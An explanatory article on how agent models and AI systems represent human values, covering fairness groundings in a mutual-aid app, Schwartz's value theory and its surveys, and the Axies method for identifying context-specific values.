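# Computational representations of human values in agent models

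## What does it mean to represent a human value in a program?

Computational representations of human values are the data structures, formulas and rules that let a software agent take account of ideas such as fairness, privacy or security when it chooses what to do. An agent here is a program, or a simulated person inside a program, that observes its surroundings and selects actions. Researchers build these representations to simulate how a society responds to a policy, to advise doctors and firefighters, and to keep the behaviour of AI systems in line with what people care about, a problem known as value alignment. A value is an abstract idea of what is desirable, used to choose and judge actions. A value system is a set of values and their relative importance to a person or group.

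### Fairness in a mutual-aid app

uHelp is a phone app through which people find help within their own social network, such as someone to cover a shift tomorrow or to lend chairs for a party. Osman and d’Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, describe how fairness came up as an important value in design meetings with potential users. The first community to adopt the app, a group of single mothers, wanted to avoid greedy members who ask for help and never offer it. Fairness, for them, meant a balance of give and take.

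Suppose the program behind an app for exchanging help stores only the number of requests and the number of offers each member has made. It doesn't record greed, need or goodwill. For fairness to affect what the program does, someone has to express it in terms of those two numbers, for example as the condition that members should not ask for help more often than they offer it. The choice of numbers also matters, because if the developers counted help given instead of offers made, a member whose offers nobody accepted would look like a freeloader.

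The developers later discussed uHelp with a community that supports older people, where the condition went against the group's values. Older members usually ask for help without volunteering, as the community expects. For its members, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. To check that, the program needs a record of how many tasks each volunteer takes on, as well as the requests and offers.

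Any representation of values needs four parts. The first is a list of values, which in the app contains only fairness. The second is a grounding for each value, which ties the word to conditions on states or actions that a program can check. The two communities used the same word but grounded it differently. The third is the importance of each value, such as how much fairness matters next to privacy or getting help quickly. The fourth is a way of using the other three to make decisions. With the same list, grounding and importance, the program could respond to a member who has asked for help nine times and offered it twice by refusing the next request, moving it down the queue, or attaching a reminder to it.

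The list can come from existing work instead of from users. At Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, whose doctors work with the same researchers, it came from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) report that the three doctors they consulted agreed on the order of importance, from most to least: justice, non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz has proposed a list of ten values for people in general.

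Osman (2025) observes in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that AI research has usually specified values through labels such as "fairness" without formally defining what they mean. A program can therefore have a variable named "fairness", with a weight attached, and still have no way to distinguish a fair situation from an unfair one.

### States, actions and the promotion of values

A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. In the app, it consists of every member's counts and whatever else the program records. An action moves the world from one state to another, and this move is called a transition. For example, when a member posts a request, their count of requests goes from four to five and the rest of the state stays the same. The description is complete only relative to the model. The state does not include whether the member asked because of a broken ankle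 or out of laziness, so no condition on the state can depend on that.

An action promotes a value if it furthers that value, and demotes it if it sets that value back. The Barcelona hospital project relies on this idea. Osman describes a collection of patient cases, each recording the patient's state, an action, and how the state changed afterwards. For each of the four principles, doctors mark whether the action promotes it, demotes it or leaves it unaffected.

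In a hypothetical case, a patient in severe pain refuses a sedative and the staff give it anyway. Relieving the pain promotes beneficence, while overriding the patient's decision demotes autonomy. Justice, which in this hospital concerns the distribution of benefits, risks and costs, is probably unaffected. The labels "promotes" and "demotes" give the direction of a change but not its size, so they can't determine on their own whether the relief justified overriding the patient. That depends on the importance of the two principles and on how the agent decides. The labels also don't show the patient's resulting condition, which may still be poor after an action that promotes beneficence.

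Whether an action promotes a value also depends on the grounding. In the single mothers' group, a fifth request from a member who has offered help twice demotes fairness. In the group that supports older people, the same request does not affect fairness until a volunteer accepts the task.

### Norms, goals and preferences

Values are easy to confuse with other things that guide behaviour. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that the literature uses values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets for alignment.

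A norm is a rule about what members of a group may, must or must not do. Norms usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations, while values apply across many of them (Schwartz 2022, *Understanding values*). Honesty, for example, may be relevant at work, in sport, in politics and among friends (European Social Survey 2023, *ESS core questionnaire human values*). *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum 2025) gives the example of a rule that doctors must not share a patient's medical records without consent. The rule reflects the value of patient privacy but covers only one kind of action by doctors, while privacy also bears on conversations in the corridor and on who can see a computer screen.

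In formal work, norms and values often play different roles in the same calculation. Norms change which future states come about, and values are the standard for assessing those states. Osman mentions gender equality, which a program might measure by the gender pay gap. A norm about pay then aligns with the value to the extent that the gap is small in the states that follow from the norm.

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about. "Find a driver for Tuesday" is a goal, and the agent can drop it once it has found a driver. A value such as fairness is never completed in this way. The psychologist Kurt Lewin argued in 1951 that people do not try to "reach" fairness, but that fairness guides what they do. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, illustrates Lewin's view with loyalty. A person who values loyalty notices when a situation has implications for it, sees some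 available actions as loyal and others as disloyal, and forms a concrete aim accordingly.

Values and goals overlap in Schwartz's own definition. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". A goal in this sense holds across situations, whereas a goal in an agent program usually belongs to one of them. McKinlay and colleagues suggest a usage that fits both, in which people form goals from their values in a particular context. They add that someone who audits the goals afterwards will not necessarily be able to see which values led to them.

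A preference ranks particular options against each other. Schwartz counts security and independence as values but not a preference for blue ties. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents that operate websites, treats the choice of vegan options as a preference because it corresponds directly to something the agent can select on the screen. A value such as universalism, which covers concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, leaves the agent several acceptable ways to act. Inferring values from preferences is therefore risky. A customer who always orders the vegan dish may care about animals, the climate or cholesterol, and a program that stores only the orders has no record of the reason.

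### What psychologists mean by a value

Agent researchers have mostly borrowed their concept of a value from social psychology, which has no single agreed definition. In 1951, the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as an individual's or group's conception of the desirable, not necessarily put into words, that influences which of the available ways, means and ends of action they choose. In 1973, the psychologist Milton Rokeach defined it as an "enduring belief" that some way of acting or some end state is personally or socially preferable to its opposite. Schwartz's definition came two decades later and builds on Rokeach's, describing values as guiding principles that vary in importance.

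These definitions disagree about whether a value is a conception, a belief or a goal. Osman and d'Inverno compare ten definitions and build on what they have in common, while staying neutral on this question. A program probably doesn't need an answer to it.

Under all three definitions, values can concern conduct as well as outcomes. A program that grounds values by checking only end states cannot represent the view that lying is wrong whatever its consequences. Osman and d'Inverno accordingly let the checkable conditions in their model apply to actions themselves. In all three definitions, values also guide choice, so a label that never affects a decision or an assessment would hardly count as a value. Kluckhohn and Rokeach both allow for values held by groups, so a program may have to record whose value it is storing.

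Scholars agree a little less about whether values are ranked. Kluckhohn's definition does not mention ranking, although selecting among ends suggests some comparison between them. Schwartz lists ordering by relative importance as one of five features of values that the literature widely agrees on, and Rokeach also thought that people rank their values differently. Steinert explains that Rokeach assumed every value ranks above or below every other, while Schwartz allows two or more values to be equally important to the same person.

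### Explicit and implicit values

A program can behave in line with a value without containing anything a reader would recognise as that value. Tzeng and Dignum distinguish explicit approaches, which translate values into structured formats such as logical rules or utility functions (formulas that score how desirable each outcome is), from implicit ones, which rely on patterns in datasets. A reward function, the formula that scores a learning agent's behaviour, can be explicit or implicit. A reader can find and question a separate term for fairness, but a single score fitted to users' ratings reflects fairness only to the extent that fairness affected those ratings.

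The argument for explicit values is largely that they help people predict and check what an agent does. McKinlay and colleagues consider it safer to embed clear, well-defined values for the task at hand, because this makes an agent easier to predict and audit. They contrast this with an agent whose only value is to satisfy its stakeholders, which they call flexible but unpredictable. Tzeng and Dignum add that nobody can verify that a system implements the intended values without a concrete specification to check it against.

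The other main advantage of representing values in a program is that the program can explain its decisions. If uHelp puts a request on hold, it can show the member that they have made nine requests and two offers, which the group considers unfair. The member can then dispute the count or the rule. Osman even includes explanation in the definition of "value-aware" AI, which must explain its own behaviour and that of others in terms of a human's value system.

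Explicit values are also easier for users to change. The group supporting older people could reject one meaning of fairness and propose another because they could see the first. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine may need only the checkable conditions to behave as intended. The more abstract layers of their model form a taxonomy that links several meanings to one word, mainly so that people can deliberate about which meaning to adopt. They expect such revisions to be common, and report that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia hold categorically different values.

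The opposing view is that a rule or formula leaves out too much to be the value itself. Tzeng and Dignum grant that rules are transparent and give consistent outputs, but think they may oversimplify. A rule about medical records doesn't account for how much privacy matters to a given patient or what a given disclosure would lead to. To cover every context, designers would have to write an exhaustive set of conditional rules and decide in advance which value takes priority when two conflict. Utility functions handle trade-offs better but have the same difficulty with exceptions and combinations.

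Some of their examples would be hard to capture in almost any fixed encoding. Someone who cares about the environment drives to work in a storm instead of cycling, and makes up for it by giving up a weekend trip by car. A program that checked each journey separately would record a violation where the person sees none. In another, two people argue from concern for the community to opposite conclusions about a polluting factory, one citing the jobs and the other the pollution. People also struggle to state their values outside concrete examples, as McKinlay and colleagues note, so an explicit list may state precisely what people only half meant.

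Learning from data spares designers from writing rules, but it is hard to establish that learned behaviour reflects a specific value, and biased or unrepresentative data can lead to unfair decisions. It is also unclear whether learning would help in the storm example, since data on single journeys would include the drive to work but not the cancelled weekend. Tzeng and Dignum still see a use for explicit values, though not in every machine. They think that some, such as robot vacuum cleaners, can do without values altogether. For systems that do need values, they consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point, but warn that its values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour.

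## What does Schwartz's theory of basic values give agent designers?

Many designers start from Schwartz's theory because it offers a finished list of values and describes which ones tend to conflict. In *Universals in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz (1992) asked what human values are about, whether a comprehensive set of them exists, how far a value means the same thing to different groups, and how values relate to each other. The resulting theory provides the list of values and a way to measure their importance, which are two of the four parts a representation needs, but it does not ground any value in facts that a program can check.

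### Ten values and the conflicts between them

Schwartz distinguishes values by the goal each one expresses. The goals come from three things every society has to deal with: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for example, exists because groups would fall apart if members never restrained impulses that hurt others. Each of the ten values covers several more specific ones. Universalism, for instance, includes equality, social justice and protecting the environment.

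| Value | Central goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
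| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

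The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so universalism and self-direction are also neighbours. Neighbours are compatible because they share a motivation. For instance, power and achievement both concern social superiority, and benevolence and conformity both call for behaviour that a close group approves of. Tradition and conformity are so similar that they share one slice of the circle, with tradition on the outside.

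Values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle conflict because acting on one tends to work against the other. Someone who pursues personal success is likely to neglect others who need help, which promotes achievement but demotes benevolence. Accepting inherited customs leaves less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Schwartz summarises these conflicts with two axes, one contrasting openness to change with conservation and the other contrasting self-enhancement with self-transcendence.

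The borders between the ten values are drawn partly for convenience. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats an earlier comparison of the values to a colour circle, where each shade passes gradually into the next.

### The two questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey consists of 56 or 57 short items, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)", which measures universalism. Respondents rate how important each item is as a guiding principle in their life, from 7 (of supreme importance) through 3 (important) and 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to my values). Most of the steps are at the upper end because people consider most values at least mildly important, according to *Basic Human Values*. A person's score for a value is the average of their ratings for its items (eight for universalism).

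The −1 rating lets respondents reject a value outright, which is useful in cross-cultural work because people in one culture may reject what people in another admire. A program that stores importance as a number from 0 to 1 cannot represent that rejection.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire is for people who find abstract items difficult, including children from the age of 11. It contains 40 short descriptions of people. One begins "It is important to him to be rich" and then mentions money and expensive things. Respondents choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and those who see themselves in this portrait score higher on power. The portraits describe what people want rather than their traits, since someone can value creativity without being creative.

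The European Social Survey, which regularly questions people across Europe, uses a version with 21 portraits. GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes the wording. The portrait for universalism describes a person who wants equal treatment and equal opportunities for everyone in the world.

### How survey answers produce a circle

Schwartz tested the circle by looking at which survey items people rate alike. People who rate "an exciting life" highly tend to rate "a varied life" highly too, and the two items have similar correlations with all the others. Smallest Space Analysis uses these correlations to place each of the 56 items as a point on a plane, so that the more strongly two items correlate, the closer together they lie.

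A cluster of points on the map counts as the region for one of the ten values if at least 70% of its items are ones Schwartz had judged beforehand to express that value. Straight lines from a common centre then divide the map into slices, whose order can be compared with the order in the theory.

Schwartz made a separate map for each of 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents in total, most of whom were schoolteachers or university students. The axis between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 of the samples, and the axis between self-enhancement and self-transcendence appeared in 94. The ten individual values were less distinct. All ten had their own region in only 29% of samples. In another 39%, eight had their own region and the other two were mixed together. Values that mixed were usually neighbours, as expected if values form a continuum.

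To check the order, Schwartz counted how many times neighbouring regions would have to swap places to match the theory. Ten samples matched perfectly, and the median was 1.7 swaps. All but one sample came significantly closer to the predicted order than a random arrangement would. The fit was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in East Asia and South America. Schwartz concludes that the two axes are very nearly universal but that the exact order of the ten values is not. All the samples came from literate societies.

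These correlations describe differences between people. Those who care a lot about power tend to give universalism a relatively low priority, but an individual can still rate both at 6. The evidence therefore doesn't justify forbidding this combination in every simulated person.

### The refinement to 19 values

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle more finely. They split self-direction into one value for thought and one for action, and also split power, security, conformity and benevolence in two. Universalism became three values: concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance. Humility and "face" (keeping up one's public image) became separate values. Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition remained single values.

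The finer division can greatly affect predictions. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society were much more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing personal security made no difference. An agent with a single number for security could not reproduce this result.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values with 6,059 people in ten countries. In 80% of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the values formed distinct regions. Designers who find 19 too many can merge neighbouring values into the original ten or the four higher-order groups.

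### How strongly do values predict behaviour?

Giving agents measured values makes sense only if those values are related to how people behave. Schwartz reports three studies that correlated the ten values with behaviour. The table gives the strongest positive and negative correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Behaviour | People | Most positive | Most negative |
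|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a money game (Israel) | 90 | Benevolence, 0.38 | Power, −0.37 |
| Voting centre-right rather than centre-left (Italy, 2001) | 2,849 | Security, 0.20 | Universalism, −0.28 |
| Political activism (France) | 1,244 | Universalism, 0.28 | Security, −0.31 |

A correlation of 0.38 means that benevolence accounts for about 14% of the variation in cooperation, while a correlation of 0.28 corresponds to about 8%. Most of the variation is left unexplained, although other predictors can explain even less. In the Italian study, income, education, age and gender each had a correlation of less than 0.08 with the vote. Values explained almost three times as much of the variation as the Big Five personality traits.

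The correlations also tend to follow the circle, decreasing in both directions from the most positive value to the most negative. If designers know that security correlates positively with a certain vote and universalism correlates negatively, they can make a reasonable guess about the correlations for the other eight values.

The money game is particularly relevant to designers who want an agent to weigh values against each other. Participants divided money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. Cooperating meant giving up a little of their own potential gain so that the other person received as much as possible. Among participants who valued benevolence highly and power little, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in each of the other three combinations of high and low scores.

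If people added up weighted values, those who scored high on both power and benevolence, or low on both, should have cooperated at a rate between those of the other two groups. Instead, they cooperated about as rarely as those who valued power highly and benevolence little. With only 90 participants in four groups, this is weak evidence against a weighted sum, but it suggests that designers should not assume people combine values by adding them up.

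Some values predict behaviour better than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the corresponding everyday behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms explain the marginal relations. If nearly everyone feels obliged to help a colleague, helping is a poor indicator of how much a person values benevolence. This may be why benevolence predicted behaviour better in the money game, where participants didn't know who their partner was.

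The strength of the relation between a value and behaviour also depends on how much someone cares about the value. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, note that earlier research usually found weak to moderate relations. In a large and varied sample, they found stronger relations among people who consider a value important than among people who don't. A model that uses the same weight to turn importance into behaviour for everyone would not reproduce this difference. However, the study used self-reported behaviour, and people who prize a value may also be keener to report acting on it.

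These correlations do not prove that values cause behaviour. Experiments by Verplanken and Holland (2002) provide better evidence, because bringing a value to mind changed what people did. Schwartz infers that a value affects behaviour only when something activates it, as a car accident might activate the value of security. Many agent models leave out activation and apply every value to every decision.

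### What designers take from the theory

Schwartz's list of values is the easiest part of the theory to reuse. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 people which of the 19 values they saw in social media posts. Raters began with broad groups of values and considered the narrower values only within groups they had marked as present. This saves a lot of work, but raters who see no conservation values in a post never consider tradition separately.

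Designers who use Schwartz's list still have to decide where a particular concern belongs. Fairness, the main value in the uHelp app, is not one of his ten values. The group of older people understood it as an even division of work, which is probably closest to equality and therefore to universalism. The single mothers' version resembles "reciprocation of favours", an item listed under security in Schwartz's survey. A developer who filed both versions under universalism would lose the difference between them.

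Survey data can give simulated people realistic values at the start of a simulation. More than 35,000 people in 20 countries answered the value questions in the 2002–3 round of the European Social Survey. A designer can turn each respondent into an agent with that person's age, education and value scores. This is better than drawing each score separately, because the scores depend on each other and on people's circumstances. In these data, age correlated at 0.33 with tradition and −0.37 with stimulation. Correlations with gender were weaker, with none above 0.18.

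Designers can set rough defaults for an agent's values even without a survey of the population they are modelling. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports considerable agreement across cultures about which values matter most and least. In the 2012 samples, caring for people close to oneself averaged 5.41 on the six-point scale and control over resources averaged 3.05, after adjusting for differences in how individuals use the scale.

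Values copied from a survey become outdated if the simulation covers many years. People tend to give more importance to values their lives allow them to pursue, so those whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more. But security and material well-being gain importance when people lack them. A simulated recession should therefore change the agents' values as well as their incomes.

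### What happens to the circle in code

Designers often store the ten values as ten separate numbers and drop the relations between them. *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a language model's answers to express the values a user asks for. It represents a text's values as ten numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers favoured training examples in which the requested values change and the others stay the same, which they call "orthogonal disentanglement".

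During training, the system uses cosine similarity to compare the values in a rewritten text with the target. The similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the target has a 1 for benevolence and 0 for everything else, a text that expresses only universalism and a text that expresses only power would both get a similarity of 0. This part of the training signal therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, even though universalism is next to benevolence on Schwartz's circle and power is on the opposite side.

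Treating the ten values as independent may be acceptable for editing text, because Schwartz's circle describes the priorities of people, and a single paragraph can express benevolence without any concern for humanity at large. Users may also want to adjust one value at a time. The simplification is a bigger problem when the scores represent a person, because drawing each score independently will produce too many agents who give high priority to both power and universalism.

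A designer could keep the continuum by giving each value an angle and treating values at similar angles as related. Schwartz and colleagues started their mapping from 19 points spaced about 19 degrees apart, although they warn that the real distances may be unequal. Some social simulations instead limit how far an agent's priorities for neighbouring values can differ.

Psychologists ignored the continuum of values long before software designers did. Schwartz and colleagues complain that all the studies using the theory had treated the ten values as discrete, even though Schwartz called the division "arbitrary" in his 1992 paper and expected that a better one might replace it.

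### Objections to the theory

Agent designers may object that Schwartz's values hold across situations, while most agents work in one setting. An agent that advises on energy policy may need to represent energy independence, and "security" is a poor substitute because it also covers street crime and family life. Schwartz would probably reply that narrower goals express basic values in a particular area of life. One argument for the European Social Survey's general value questions was that separate questions about work, religion or politics had led to piecemeal findings. That is a good reason for a survey to use general values, but it does not help an energy adviser much. Researchers have since compared Schwartz's list with lists made for a single setting.

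The list may also have gaps. It contains no value for truth or knowledge, which an agent that summarises medical evidence would presumably need. Schwartz's survey includes related items, but they belong to four different values: wisdom to universalism, curiosity to self-direction, intelligence to achievement and honesty to benevolence. Spirituality was a candidate for an eleventh value, but Schwartz rejected it because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples. That rule is sensible for comparing countries, but an agent that supports hospice patients might still need a value for spirituality.

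Schwartz's evidence that the survey omits nothing major comes partly from local researchers, who added values they thought it lacked. Nearly all of these fell into the expected regions. For example, "clever" fell into achievement. The exception was a group of four values about good citizenship, which formed its own region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. Leaving out all the items for one higher-order group also produces a visible hole in the map, and the map from the full survey has no such holes.

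These tests are informative but fairly easy to pass, because the lines divide the whole plane into slices and any new item has to land in one of them. An item's position shows only which other items people rate similarly. Truth-seeking could fall within self-direction on the map and still require an agent to behave quite differently. Schwartz does not regard the tests as definitive proof either.

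The order of the values is also less settled than it looks in the usual diagram. In the 2012 study, benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples, so benevolence was next to self-direction. *Toward refining the theory of basic human values* (2012) notes that statistical studies often cannot clearly separate neighbouring values such as power and achievement. One item, being healthy, was far from the other security items in 45% of 255 samples.

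Defenders of the theory can point out that these problems mostly concern neighbouring values. The four higher-order groups appeared in all 15 samples, and Schwartz (2022) still describes conflicts such as power against universalism as near-universal. It seems reasonable for designers to rely on the opposition between the four groups and to avoid rules that depend on exactly which values are adjacent.

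### Rokeach's survey and Moral Foundations Theory

Before Schwartz, the standard instrument for measuring values was a survey that Rokeach published in 1973. It lists 18 "terminal" values, which are end states such as a world at peace, and 18 "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving such as being honest. Respondents rank each list from most to least important. A program can easily store these rankings and, when two values on the same list conflict, choose the higher-ranked one.

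Schwartz preferred rating values to ranking them, because ratings allow ties and don't force people to compare values that seem incomparable to them, such as health and social order. Ranking also can't show that someone rejects a value, and adding a value to the list can change the ranks of the others but not their ratings. But when people rate almost everything as important, a program has little information about which values to prioritize.

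Schwartz also found no evidence that people's priorities divide into end states and ways of behaving. In a 1989 study by Weishut, 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values both as end states and as ways of behaving, and the results were virtually the same. Programmers still need the distinction because a grounding can apply to states or to actions.

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists, has the narrower purpose of explaining how people judge right and wrong. Its original list consists of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Listing fairness separately would suit the uHelp developers, but the theory leaves out pleasure, excitement and personal success, since people don't usually regard them as moral requirements. It also has no equivalent of Schwartz's circle to suggest which foundations will conflict. The theory may suit an agent that has to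 anticipate moral disapproval, but an agent that simulates how people choose a job or a holiday needs the self-interested values too.

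## How are the values that matter in one setting identified?

In spring 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents how it should switch to renewable energy. If a program had summarised their answers using Schwartz's list of values, it might have reported that residents rank security above self-direction, but the council would still not know whether to allow wind turbines in open countryside. If the council learned that residents care more about landscape preservation than about energy independence, it would have a reason to look for other sites, even if the municipality then had to buy more power from elsewhere.

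Context-specific values, such as landscape preservation and energy independence, apply to one setting and are defined for it. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) argues that agents need such values because general ones may be irrelevant or ambiguous in a given setting. For example, physical health is mostly irrelevant on social media. Privacy does matter there, but an agent has to know whether it means being left alone or controlling one's information.

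A person's priorities can change with the setting. Someone who usually puts freedom before safety may do the opposite in a pandemic, so that person's score on a general values survey could mislead an agent that advises on lockdowns.

The drawback is that every setting needs its own list of values. Designers who make such a list give up the survey data and the known pattern of conflicts between values that come with Schwartz's theory, and they can't easily compare results between settings.

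### Identification, estimation and aggregation

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "value inference" for the process of working out what a group of people values, and divides it into three steps. Identification produces the list of values relevant to a decision. Estimation works out how each person prioritises those values. Aggregation combines the individual priorities into a value system for the group, or into several if people fall into distinct subgroups.

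All three steps draw on what people choose and the reasons they give. The researchers are wary of simply asking people to rank values, because the answers are often hypothetical and don't match what people do.

The consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân has since provided data for the later steps. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses estimated value systems for 876 participants. Each value system consists of a ranking of five values and a table of ones and zeros showing which values are relevant to which policy option. Grouping participants with similar value systems could help the government propose different policies for different parts of the municipality.

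Aggregation also involves an ethical choice. The group's value system can be the one closest to the majority's, or the one that stays as close as possible to that of the most dissatisfied person.

Mistakes in identifying values carry over into estimation and aggregation. If a resident's main concern is missing from the list of values, estimation can only rank the values they care about less. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* describes a fictional citizen, Amber, whose estimated priorities differ noticeably from those of society. Before accepting the difference, her software agent checks whether the list leaves out something she cares about, whether it has misread her behaviour, and whether the aggregation should be reconsidered.

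### How Axies builds a list

Axies is a method for identifying the values that matter in a particular setting. Software selects opinions about a topic, and a small group of people reads them and names the values behind them. Naming the value behind a specific opinion is a more concrete task than deciding which values matter in, for example, energy policy.

The opinions come from Participatory Value Evaluations, a type of online consultation. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes one about heating in Utrecht. Participants see realistic policy options, targets such as lower CO₂ emissions, and limits such as the available funds. They then choose as if they were policymakers and can explain their choices. In a Dutch consultation on lifting Covid-19 restrictions, a participant who wanted nursing homes to allow visitors wrote that loneliness and isolation were a bigger killer than the virus.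 A reader could infer that mental health is at stake, although the comment doesn't name a value.

A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each opinion into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software measures the difference between two texts using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

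People who use Axies to name values are called annotators. When they add a value, they give it a name and some keywords. For mental health, the keywords were "loneliness", "quality of life" and "stress". The software then computes a vector for the value v from its name n and keywords k₁ to kₘ:

M(v) = (M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)) / ‖M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)‖

M converts text into a vector. The formula adds the vectors for the name and the keywords, then scales the sum to a length of 1. The name counts no more than any single keyword, so carelessly chosen keywords can move a value's vector far from what its name suggests.

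Annotators can't read all 60,000 opinions, so the software selects which ones to show them by a rule called farthest-first traversal. For each unread opinion, it measures the distance to the nearest item on record, which is either an opinion the group has already seen or a value the annotator has already listed. It then shows the annotator the opinion for which this distance is greatest. For example, if one unread opinion is 0.1 and 0.8 away from the two items on record, and another is 0.4 and 0.5 away, the software shows the second, because the first is very similar to something already covered.

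The annotators in a group share a record of the opinions they have seen, which reduces overlap, but each keeps their own list of values. Selecting opinions this way is good for finding unusual concerns, but it makes the number of times a value comes up during reading a poor measure of how many citizens hold it.

For each opinion, an annotator can add a value, change an existing one or move on. The software suggests five keywords for every new name. Annotators decide when to stop, but they are advised to continue until several opinions in a row have led to no changes. A chart shows how different each new opinion was from the earlier material and what the annotator did with it. Annotators can also ask for opinions similar to a value that still seems vague.

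The group then combines the individual lists in a phase called consolidation. The software shows the two most similar values first, since these are the most likely to be duplicates. Whoever proposed each value explains it, and the group merges the two, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them unchanged. The group continues pair by pair until the members agree that the list needs no more work.

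Finally, the group checks each value against five of the six features of values that Schwartz describes, leaving out the requirement that values apply across contexts. It also writes a "defining goal" to explain what holding the value means. For economic prosperity, the goal was being able to pay for what you need.

### Two groups, four lists

Liscio and colleagues tried the method on 59,461 opinions about Covid-19 measures and 3,221 about energy in Súdwest-Fryslân. They machine-translated the opinions from Dutch into English because not all the annotators were fluent in Dutch. Each of two groups of three annotators made one list of values per topic. All six were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers working on topics related to values.

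Individual reading took a little over an hour per topic and produced about 12 values per person. Consolidation took 105 to 120 minutes. A finished list therefore required about three hours from each of three people, which is less time than most consultations take.

| Topic | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being | Acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
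| Energy | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

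Some of these entries are not values in the usual sense. Inevitability is hard to see as an idea of what is desirable. Distrust is closer to a political position, since its defining goal is that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems. An agent that needs criteria for judging outcomes may have to reword or drop such entries.

### How the lists compared with Schwartz's

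In 2022, the team published a larger evaluation that included Schwartz's ten values. It relied on two raters, whom the researchers call policy experts, and on paid online workers. Of the 115 workers who completed the task, the researchers kept the 72 who passed enough attention checks.

To judge how specific each value was to a topic, the raters scored from 1 to 5 how much knowing citizens' preferences about that value would help a policymaker. They saw all the values in random order and weren't told which list each came from. For Covid-19 policy, they rated the Covid-19 values significantly higher than the energy values and Schwartz's values. For energy policy, they rated the energy values highest. The differences were large in both cases.

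This supports the argument for context-specific values, but the policy experts were two graduate students with a background in technology and policy. They had also rated the same four lists for the earlier study, and their ratings of individual values were not very stable. In 2021, their average rating for "care" was below 3 for Covid-19 policy, but in 2022, "control" was the only Covid-19 value that low. Some values were also useful outside their own topic. Fairness, for example, scored above 3 for both topics.

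Workers rated Schwartz's values as significantly clearer than the energy values, by a large margin, but his values and the Covid-19 values did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that years of refinement have made Schwartz's list easier to understand, while energy independence is a specialised idea. Most of the new values were still clear enough, with 81% averaging at least 4 out of 5 and only distrust averaging below 3.

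The workers also rated how easily they could tell pairs of values apart. The lists did not differ significantly in these ratings, although the share of pairs with an average rating below 3 was lowest for Schwartz's values (11%), followed by the Covid-19 values (14%) and the energy values (23%). Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle were hard to distinguish, as his theory predicts, with conformity and tradition scoring only 1.67.

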